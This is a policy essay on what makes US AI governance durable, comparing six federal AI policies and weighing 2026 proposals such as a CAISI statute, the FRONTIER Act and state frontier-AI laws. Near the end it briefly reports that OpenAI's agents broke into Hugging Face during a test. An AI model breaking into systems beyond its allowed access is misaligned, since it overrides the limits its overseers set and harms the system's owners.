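Ball's experience supports Kingdon's claim that solutions have to exist before a policy window opens. Ball thought the White House was a poor place to develop ideas ("You have to come in with ideas fully baked," he said), and he did most of the research for the Action Plan before he joined.

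Kingdon's theory therefore best explains why so much of the 2016 agenda came back. It explains less about why policies last, since an election can open a policy window for repeal as easily as for a new programme. Windows are also easy to identify afterwards, but nobody could have used the theory in 2024 to predict that a hacking model would change the administration's mind two years later.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compared what happened to major American reforms after they were enacted, and found that they lasted when people and companies rearranged their affairs around them. Airline deregulation lasted because it transformed the industry, and reversing it would have meant rebuilding the old one. But Congress gradually restored many of the tax breaks it had removed in 1986, because the groups that wanted them were still there.

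The NAIRR comes closest to creating supporters in this way, because the researchers who depend on it would notice if it closed. The reporting duty created no comparable group. Any benefit to the public would have been accidents that didn't happen, while the burden fell on a few companies that knew exactly how large it was.

Evidence from other agencies also suggests that organized supporters matter to survival. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares four agencies that members of Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s and 1990s. Three closed, including the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and technology. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes partly to an active network of supporters. The argument rests on only four cases, much the same weakness as in any comparison of AI policies.

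### Adding, redirecting and neglecting

A policy can change a great deal without being repealed. Kathleen Thelen, Jacob Hacker and other scholars of long-lived institutions distinguish conversion and drift from *layering*, in which reformers add new parts to the old ones. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Thelen argued that the likely kind of change depends on whether defenders can block a formal change and how much discretion officials have in applying the rules.

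If defenders can block change, Mahoney and Thelen expect layering when the rules leave officials little discretion and drift when the rules leave them more. If defenders can't block change, Mahoney and Thelen expect outright removal when officials have little discretion and conversion when they have a lot.

This explanation fits three AI policies. Nobody could stop Trump from cancelling the reporting duty or Lutnick from changing the AI Safety Institute. Trump removed the duty, whose rules were fairly precise, while Lutnick converted the institute, whose mission was loose. The AI in Government Act was hard to repeal, but OMB could delay the required memorandum with few consequences, and the act drifted until late 2023.

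The research plan fits Mahoney and Thelen's scheme less well. Its defenders had no veto and its wording was open to interpretation, so under the scheme it should have been converted to new purposes early. Instead, the first Trump administration added an eighth strategy and the Biden administration a ninth, probably because officials had no strong objection to the original seven. The scheme is better at predicting how opponents will change a policy than whether the policy will have opponents.

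### How long orders and agencies last

Larger datasets show how often American presidents undo each other's work. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) applied survival analysis, a method for studying how long things last, to executive orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. It found that how long an order lasts depends on both its own features and later political conditions. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that builds on this work, reports that presidents later changed half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders counted in more than one group.

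*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky 2024) extended Thrower's data to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. It found that 74% of the non-ceremonial orders had never been revoked. On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 6.6 points lower if the order did something hard to reverse, such as selling land, moving troops or creating a new office.

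These estimates should be treated with some caution. In their supplement, Lowande and Poznansky report correcting errors in the original dataset, including 65 orders matched with the wrong revoking president. They also found that many of the political effects changed in size or direction depending on which other factors they included. Disagreement between the two presidents was the most reliable predictor. One order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data, and most of the orders it cancelled had already served their purpose.

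Presidents have so far inherited four main AI orders from a predecessor of the other party. Biden kept Trump's orders of 2019 and 2020. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order and January 2025 infrastructure order within about six months of returning to office. Historically, an ordinary order had only around a 15% chance of being revoked in the next term, even under an opposing president, so Trump's quick revocations were unusual, while Biden's restraint was normal.

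But Biden's 2023 order was unusual because Trump had campaigned against it. Trump also revoked an unusually large number of documents in 2025. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in 2001, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017. In 2025 Trump cancelled 78 documents on his first day. Some were memoranda, so the comparison is inexact, but the older rates probably understate the risk of revocation now.

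Researchers have also suggested that the way a president makes an order affects how long it lasts. Thrower writes in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* that orders made amid conflict between the president and Congress last longer, apparently because they are better drafted and have broader support. This can't explain the difference among the AI orders, since presidents signed all four when the other party held at least one house of Congress. Wider consultation with agencies may also help, but Biden's 2023 order came out of months of meetings and lasted only 15 months.

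The type of order may matter more. Lowande and Poznansky classify orders that set up task forces or ask for recommendations as easy to reverse. Most provisions of the AI orders were of this kind or, like the reporting duty, needed continuing enforcement. Presidents now rely heavily on executive orders. States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026) counted 292 from Trump between January 20, 2025 and October 22, 2026, more than either Obama or George W. Bush signed in eight years.

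Agencies are less permanent than people tend to think. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) tracked 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the end of that period. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Herbert Kaufman had earlier found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, but his sample favoured survivors because it left out agencies that started after 1923 and closed before 1973.

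Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main reasons agencies were closed. Agencies that Congress creates by statute are harder to close, because closing them takes another law and because they can gain supporters on congressional committees. But a new majority can pass that law. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) therefore looked at agencies that Congress had shielded from the president, for example by giving their leaders fixed terms or letting them bypass OMB's budget review, and found that they last longer. Lewis argues that with less presidential influence they stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them.

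CAISI has no such protection, as its change of leadership in 2026 showed, and it faced a hostile new president in 2025. By Lewis's measure it was at high risk. It still counts as a survivor, because Lewis treats an agency as dead only if it disappears completely or if its name, location and function all change, and the institute stayed at NIST. The comparison is loose, though, because Lewis studied whole agencies and CAISI is a small office inside one.

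*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) offers an account that fits CAISI better. It assumes that ending an agency is costly and irreversible, which gives politicians a reason to wait. Renaming the institute and changing its priorities took little effort, and the administration still had testers when it wanted them a year later.

Good work may not protect an agency much. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies created by earlier ministers, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed performance targets were no more likely to be closed. The British AI Council was a different kind of body, but its closure by a later prime minister of the same party looks similar.

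### Six cases compared

The table rates six policies as they stood in January 2025, when Trump returned to office. The costs are those to the government.

| Policy | Instrument | Cost | Conflict | Vagueness | Home | Organized supporters | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research plan | NSTC plan; a statute requires updates | Low | Low | High | NSTC and research agencies | Strong: researchers, universities | Most headings kept; new plan overdue |
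| Research computing resource (NAIRR) | Pilot under an executive order | Medium | Low | Medium | National Science Foundation | Strong: universities, companies | Kept and expanded |
| Chief AI officers | Executive order and OMB memorandum | Low | Low | Low | OMB and each agency | Moderate: agencies, contractors | Kept |
| CAISI, then AISI | Commerce secretary's announcement | Low | Medium | Medium | NIST | Moderate: companies, safety groups | Converted; testing kept |
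| AI Bill of Rights | White paper | Very low | High | High | OSTP | Weak in the new administration: civil rights and privacy groups | Mostly dropped |
| Compulsory model reporting | Executive order under the Defense Production Act | Low | High | Low | Commerce Department | Weak: safety groups | Revoked |

Of the factors in the table, conflict and organized support best separate the policies that lasted from those that didn't. Trump's officials dropped or revoked only the two highly contested policies. Organized support divides the policies the same way, and six cases are too few to show which factor matters more. The two probably affect each other, since a policy with many supporters in both parties causes less conflict.

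Legal form explains survival less well than one might expect. Two of the survivors, the NAIRR and the chief AI officers, began under the same executive order as the reporting duty, and both outlasted the order. AISI had an even weaker legal basis. Vagueness doesn't distinguish the policies that survived from those that didn't, because only one of the two clearest survived and only one of the two vaguest. Cost doesn't either, because all six were cheap by federal standards and the most expensive survived.

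The most informative comparison is between AISI and the reporting duty, which shared a subject, a home department and a starting date. The clearest difference between them is that only the reporting duty was compulsory.

The match between conflict and survival could still be luck. If each of the six factors were unrelated to survival and picked two of the six cases at random, any given factor would have a 1 in 15 chance of picking the two that did not survive. The chance that at least one of the six factors would pick those two is about 34%. The real factors overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide, but a pattern in six cases is weak evidence.

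Hindsight can also bias the ratings. Anyone rating conflict now knows which policies Trump revoked and may be tempted to rate those as the most contested. Someone who gave more weight to Lutnick's criticisms could rate AISI "high", and the neat division would disappear.

Forecasts made before the election don't have this problem. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expected trouble for the reporting duty but little dispute over guidance on agencies' own use of AI or on protecting consumers from harmful AI. It was right about the reporting duty and largely right about the agencies, but it underestimated how much a second Trump administration would object to protections against unfair algorithms.

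### People as carriers

The careers of a few officials connect these policies in ways the documents don't show. Lynne Parker, a computer scientist then at the National Science Foundation, and Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA, co-chaired the task force that wrote the 2016 research plan. Parker joined OSTP under Trump in 2018 and became the first director of the National AI Initiative Office in January 2021. She stayed under Biden until 2022 and returned to OSTP in 2025. Parker, who had helped write the plan, was therefore in the White House for much of the decade in which officials revised it.

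Matheny's career is more closely connected to frontier safety. He founded CSET after leaving IARPA, and in 2022 he left Biden's White House to head RAND, a research organization that advises the government. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft parts of Biden's AI order, including the reporting requirements.

That report makes it less certain that the Biden administration arrived at the idea behind Recommendation 12 independently. Matheny knew the 2016 work very well, but he had also spent years working on catastrophic risks from technology and would probably have favoured company reports anyway. His career shows how the idea could have reached the Biden administration, but it doesn't show that the idea began in 2016.

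Kratsios is the obvious link between Trump's two terms, but he also shows how little an official may carry from one to the next. The research plan he introduced in 2019 kept the Obama administration's strategy on ethics, but the 2026 research categories, drawn up while he led OSTP, omit it. A senior official brings experience and contacts to a new job, but how he uses them still depends largely on the president's priorities.

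Knowledge can also pass between administrations without anyone returning to government. Ball told Statecraft that he had sought out former OSTP staff from every administration since Clinton's second term and asked them how to be effective at the office. He left within months of joining, and thought carrying out the Action Plan needed people with closer relationships inside the agencies.

Parker's career could explain why the research plan survived, and the numbered recommendations had nobody like her in the White House after January 2017. However, the plan also caused little conflict and had strong supporters, so it might have lasted without her. There is also a selection problem, because people who stayed through several administrations are easy to find, while few people have traced the officials who tried to carry a policy forward and failed.

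### Continuity or a partisan break

Some analysts think the parties largely agree on AI and differ mostly in rhetoric. Brookings made the strongest case for this view in May 2025, when it described a consistent strategy across three administrations. At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, and Trump's OMB told the rest to do so. Brookings argued that this continuity would protect the money and effort agencies had already put into managing AI.

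Friedler and Selbst (2025) accept part of this in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*. They found that the Biden and Trump memoranda share five main points about how agencies should control their own AI. These rules affect decisions agencies make. Agencies listed over 1,700 uses of AI for 2024 and identified 227 as high-impact.

But Friedler and Selbst also describe AI policy since 2025 as an "ideologically polarized battleground", in contrast to Trump's first term. They found two breaks between the memoranda: the later one dropped notice to people affected by AI and narrowed protection against discrimination. The second change is larger than it looks, because Trump separately told agencies to stop treating disparate impact as unlawful discrimination. A rule has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it, and algorithms often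 discriminate this way.

Both accounts are right about part of the record. The parties have mostly agreed on funding research, providing computing power and organizing the government's own use of AI. They have disagreed about the rights of people affected by algorithms and about ongoing duties for AI companies. Brookings mainly compared the rules for agencies, where the parties agree most, so its conclusion doesn't extend to frontier safety. Its evidence also covers only what the memoranda require, and Friedler and Selbst doubted that the administration would follow even its own rules.

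Lowande and Poznansky argue that a president gains something from revoking an opponent's order even if little changes as a result, because revoking it shows supporters where he stands. This helps to explain the mix of break and continuity under Trump, who could gain that benefit on his first day and still keep chief AI officers, the computing pilot and a testing institute that his officials found useful.

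In 2026 the Trump administration came to want frontier models tested before release, as the Biden administration had, but it did not restore the requirement that companies report to the government. Officials of both parties now think the government should know what these models can do, though they still disagree about whether companies should have to tell it.

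## What would make frontier AI safety policy last

Federal testing of frontier models survived 2025 because it was cheap, voluntary and useful to the new administration. Those conditions may not hold under the next president. Several 2026 proposals would give the testing firmer support, but some would also make mistakes harder to correct.

### A statute for CAISI

A commerce secretary set up CAISI's predecessor by announcement, and a later secretary could close CAISI the same way. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make the center's work permanent. MeriTalk traces his proposal to the recommendations of a bipartisan House task force he co-led.

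His main bill for this purpose is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which he introduced in June with Democratic and Republican cosponsors. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It then stalled, and none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill had apparently not passed by early December. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, perhaps as part of a larger bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

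The bill would keep the center in NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The director would make voluntary testing agreements with companies, evaluate American and foreign models, and have a place in any White House process on AI policy. That would correct an omission in the June 2026 order on frontier models, which doesn't mention CAISI.

The bill also revives part of Recommendation 10. The director would compare American and foreign systems against "key artificial intelligence capabilities milestones". Each year the commerce secretary would tell two congressional committees which security-related capabilities AI had gained or might plausibly gain soon. As in 2016, there would be no instructions for how anyone should respond to the findings.

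Lewis's research on federal agencies supports using a statute, since agencies that Congress creates by law are harder to close. But Lewis also found that protection from the president helps agencies last, and this bill offers little. The commerce secretary would choose the director, who would have no fixed term. The law would also expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the center would keep its legal basis through the change of president in January 2029 and lose it about three years later.

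A more serious objection is that a statute can preserve an office without preserving its work. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding, and never repealed the law that created it. A hostile secretary could similarly keep CAISI open but appoint a weak director and have it run few tests.

The bill also bars every level of government from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gives the center. This should make companies more willing to cooperate. But if the center learned from a company's data that a model could help amateurs make a biological weapon, regulators could not act on that information.

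Trump could also veto any new bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees that threat as a chance to pass light rules. A bill that both Trump and a Democratic Congress could accept would be modest, but fewer opponents would want to repeal it.

### Money for more than one year

Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2032, less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

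Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said the center should perhaps get even more than the amendments proposed. An earlier draft bill would have authorized $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop.

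Multi-year appropriations, unlike authorizations, would help the center recruit specialists. A specialist is more likely to leave a well-paid job at an AI company for a post with three years of funding than for one that depends on next autumn's budget. The center could also plan tests that take longer than a year to develop.

The history of public broadcasting suggests that advance funding protects a body from delay and neglect, but not from a congressional majority that wants to close it. For decades Congress funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance, partly to shield it from political pressure. In July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years, and the corporation began to shut down.

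Annual budgets do let Congress cut a center that does poor work. CAISI's work is hard to judge because much of it is confidential. Three-year funding with a published report before renewal would be a reasonable compromise.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

The NSA's director helps to set the secret benchmark under Executive Order 14409 and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch errors. It proposes two changes:

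1. The Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from the research centers that the government already funds, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.
2. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. The criteria would depend on what an organization does.

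Liu takes the first idea from FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, in which outsiders assess the services and officials authorize them. The research centers have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies.

Publishing the criteria for early access would probably do more to make the programme last. A water company that knows it qualifies has a reason to complain if its access stops. There is some evidence that openness works. Several agencies published missing AI inventories after Stanford researchers pointed out that they were missing. However, pressing an agency to publish a list is easier than making it keep a programme.

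Liu acknowledges that assessors would add time and cost, but replies that the centers already have the contracts and facilities they need. That answers the objection about setting them up, but a slow review could still use up much of the order's 30-day limit. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, also pays several of the proposed assessors. They would be independent of the AI companies but much less independent of the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking.

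The most ambitious federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would rely on private assessors instead. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three levels of duty, and each level includes the duties of those above it in the table. Revenue and spending are measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
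|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

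If a company's framework says that it will test every model for one afternoon, an auditor checks that it did, while a verifier judges whether one afternoon is enough. The September 2026 accord between Trump and six companies also calls for outside assessment, but the bill would add licences, access to company records and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, King argues that the system would adapt well because experts rather than Congress would handle the technical details. It might also last, since the verifiers would form an industry with a direct interest in keeping the law in place.

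Each company would choose and pay its own verifier, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. King expects competition to reward good work and points out that developers won't want a slow or expensive verifier, but they may not want a strict one either. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities for the banks that paid them. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could withdraw a verifier's licence, and GAO would report each year on the industry's independence. These safeguards would help only if officials at the department were willing to withdraw licences.

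By September, the House had taken no action on the FRONTIER Act beyond referring it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Like the CAISI bill, it will expire at the end of this Congress if it doesn't pass.

### Voluntary accords and contracts

A voluntary accord can begin without Congress and provokes little opposition, and a new president can't revoke a company's promise. The 2024 testing agreements are the best evidence for this approach, because testing continued after Trump revoked Biden's order.

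A company is most likely to break a promise when keeping it would do it the most harm, for example when a rival is about to release a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic were reluctant to give Britain's AI Security Institute their new models in 2026, which is discouraging. An accord can therefore remain formally in place while companies stop serving its purpose.

Government purchasing can make some promises binding. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defense secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors and issue voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A company that wanted a contract would have to accept the requirements, and the department would have its own reasons to read the reports.

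This would cover only companies that want to sell to the Pentagon, and the government could use the same leverage for other ends, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. A reporting rule would be safer if it applied equally to every large contractor and officials couldn't change it during a dispute with one of them.

### State laws as a second source

Three states have passed laws on frontier models that don't depend on who is president. The dates and duties below come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

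| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

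New York's law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These states now require some of what Recommendation 12 left industry to do voluntarily in 2016, although the reports go first to state officials.

Having three laws instead of one makes frontier AI safety policy somewhat more likely to last. If each law has a 30% chance of repeal over the next ten years, and the three decisions are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.3³, or about 3%. A company that has already built a reporting system for California also has less to gain from repeal in Illinois.

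But Congress could override all three at once. A 20% chance of that would raise the chance of losing all three to about 22%. These figures are invented, but they show why companies that dislike state rules would concentrate on Congress. The states' decisions also aren't fully independent, since Democrats control all three governments and the same companies lobby in each.

States also lack the NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks and the federal laboratories' experience with nuclear weapons. They can require a company to report an incident, but they are poorly placed to test a model for the most dangerous capabilities, so state laws are a better backup for disclosure than for testing.

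### The fight over preemption

Preemption means federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in a large budget bill. Senators tried to save the idea by tying it to federal broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

That vote is weaker evidence of opposition to preemption than it looks, because Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, was among the 99 who voted against it after a compromise collapsed. It does show that hardly any senators wanted to defend a long ban on state rules with no federal rules to replace them.

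In December 2025 Trump tried another approach, an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband funding. The order also asked for a proposal to Congress, and the White House published a blueprint in March 2026. By August no federal framework had advanced out of committee, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026).

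Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since that order. EPIC is right that a president can't cancel a state law by order. Its claim about agencies is too broad, because an agency can override state law when Congress gives it that power. No statute clearly gives any agency that power over frontier AI.

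The best argument for preemption is that a model is the same product in every state. Under separate state laws, developers might have to file several versions of the same report or meet contradictory requirements. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte's supporters want one national standard to avoid a "patchwork". A second, democratic argument is that a few large states can set rules for a technology that everyone uses, while voters elsewhere have no say.

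Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has had years to write a national standard and hasn't. States can also try different rules, so that mistakes stay local and other states can copy what works. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that states were testing various approaches but still disagreed on definitions and scope. The three laws in force or about to take effect are similar enough that differing state rules are more of a future risk than a present burden.

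The sponsors of the federal bills have already made concessions. Their first draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed overriding state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states also signed a letter opposing the override.

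The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but they could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause bars only "new" duties, and the summary doesn't make clear how it would affect laws already passed.

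This is a much better bargain than the 2025 ban, since companies would get one set of rules and the public would get federal enforcement. But if a later Congress or commerce secretary weakened the federal system, states couldn't fill the gap. A federal minimum that states could exceed would be safer, though companies would lose much of the uniformity they want. Another solution would be to let state laws apply again whenever the federal government stopped enforcing its own.

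### Lasting and adapting

Some policies should not last. The 2016 judgement that concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy was not binding, so Biden could act on a different one. If Congress had responded to that judgement by barring agencies from spending money on the subject, officials who wanted to study loss of control in 2023 would first have needed a new statute.

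Climate policy has faced this problem for longer. Companies need stable rules to plan power stations that last for 40 years, but the science and technology change in the meantime. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 therefore makes its process for setting emissions targets harder to change than the targets themselves. The government must set five-year limits on emissions about 12 years ahead, with advice from an independent committee. In 2019 Parliament raised the 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero without passing a new act.

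*The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021), based on interviews with experts, credits the UK Climate Change Act with improving both political debate and results, especially in electricity. But in October 2025 the Conservatives, who had backed the act in 2008, promised to repeal it.

The European Union's experience with biofuels suggests that the kind of support that protects a good policy can also protect a mistaken one. In 2009 the EU required 10% of transport energy to come from renewable sources by 2020, which in practice meant a lot of fuel from crops. Evidence then grew that this could cause farmers elsewhere to clear forests. In 2012 the European Commission proposed to limit the contribution from food crops to 5%, but by then farmers and fuel producers had invested in the policy, and the limit that became law in 2015 was 7%. Andrew Jordan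 and Brendan Moore include biofuels among their cases in *Durable by Design?* (2020), a study of how climate policies create supporters and opponents.

For AI, the main ways to combine stability with change are review dates, adjustable thresholds and duties defined by function.

Review dates and sunset clauses both prompt the government to reconsider a rule, but they have different effects if it misses the deadline. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency has often been late, but the old standards stay in force until it finishes. Under a sunset clause, like the one in the CAISI bill, the law ends unless Congress renews it. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks had wide support in both parties, but it lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because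 Congress missed the deadline. A safety programme is therefore better off with a review date than a sunset clause. A sunset clause is better suited to preemption, because states would regain their powers if Congress failed to act.

Adjustable thresholds are quicker to change, but it matters which way officials can move them. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. King objects that better methods may let a company build an equally capable model with less computing. If the computing needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years and fall below the threshold. King would let officials move the threshold both ways and add tests of dangerous capabilities as another trigger.

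The one-way rule is meant to reassure smaller companies that officials won't gradually bring them under the law, but the greater risk is that officials will weaken it. In *Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change* (2009), the legal scholar Richard Lazarus argued that climate laws should be harder to weaken than to strengthen, because the people who gain from weakening them are powerful and most of the people who would suffer are not yet around to object. The FRONTIER Act's threshold does the opposite, since a future official could weaken the law by rule but would need Congress to extend it.

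The CAISI bill gives the center's director more freedom, including the power to define a frontier system by its capabilities and to update that definition. A definition like this adapts better than a fixed number, but a director who disliked testing could make it so narrow that almost nothing counted. Requiring published reasons and independent advice for every change would make that harder to do quietly.

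Duties defined by function should last longest. The Clean Air Act's definition of an air pollutant is so broad that in 2007 the Supreme Court found it covered greenhouse gases, which few members of Congress had in mind in 1970. Similarly, a duty to report any loss of control of an AI system could apply to a chatbot, a robot or a system nobody has built yet. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report critical safety incidents works this way.

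However, people can disagree about what broad wording covers. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add specific language on containment after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. Officials can also interpret the same wording differently. The Environmental Protection Agency formally found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endangered the public, but under Trump in 2025 it set out to withdraw that finding, although Congress had not changed the definition.

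The best combination for frontier AI is probably a broad duty in statute, a threshold that officials can publicly raise or lower, and a review every two or three years, with the rules staying in force if a review is late. Climate law supports the general approach but not those exact intervals. Emissions are much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so a committee of AI advisers would have less solid evidence than Britain's climate committee.

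### The case for easy reversal

Voters elected Trump after he promised to cancel Biden's AI order, and Congress had never voted for that order's reporting requirement. One president had created the requirement by signing an order, so it is hard to argue that another should have needed to do more to remove it. If officials could easily protect such rules from the next election, they would have less reason to seek wide support for them.

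This argument goes back at least to 1789, when Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but can't bind the next. He suggested that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that some of what one generation does, such as paying for improvements, benefits later ones, and that constant expiry would leave everyone uncertain about their rights.

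Being able to reverse policy easily has also sometimes been good for AI safety. The Trump administration was able to change course within weeks of the alarm over Mythos because no law committed it to its earlier view. A statute written in early 2025 might well have forbidden what officials wanted to do in 2026.

This is a strong argument against putting a policy beyond the reach of voters, for example through long contracts or secret agreements. It is much weaker against an ordinary statute, which both houses of Congress must pass, usually with the president's signature, and which a later majority can repeal in the same way. A statute arguably has a better democratic claim than an executive order, which a president can issue or cancel alone.

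The argument also assumes that a bad decision can be reversed in time. A country that regulates too much can repeal the rules and recover most of what it lost, though perhaps not its lead over China, but one that stops monitoring AI can't undo a catastrophe by restoring the rules. That is a reason to make the basic duties to test and report harder to remove than the rest of AI policy. It doesn't justify the same protection for detailed limits on what companies may build, because officials are much more likely to get those wrong.
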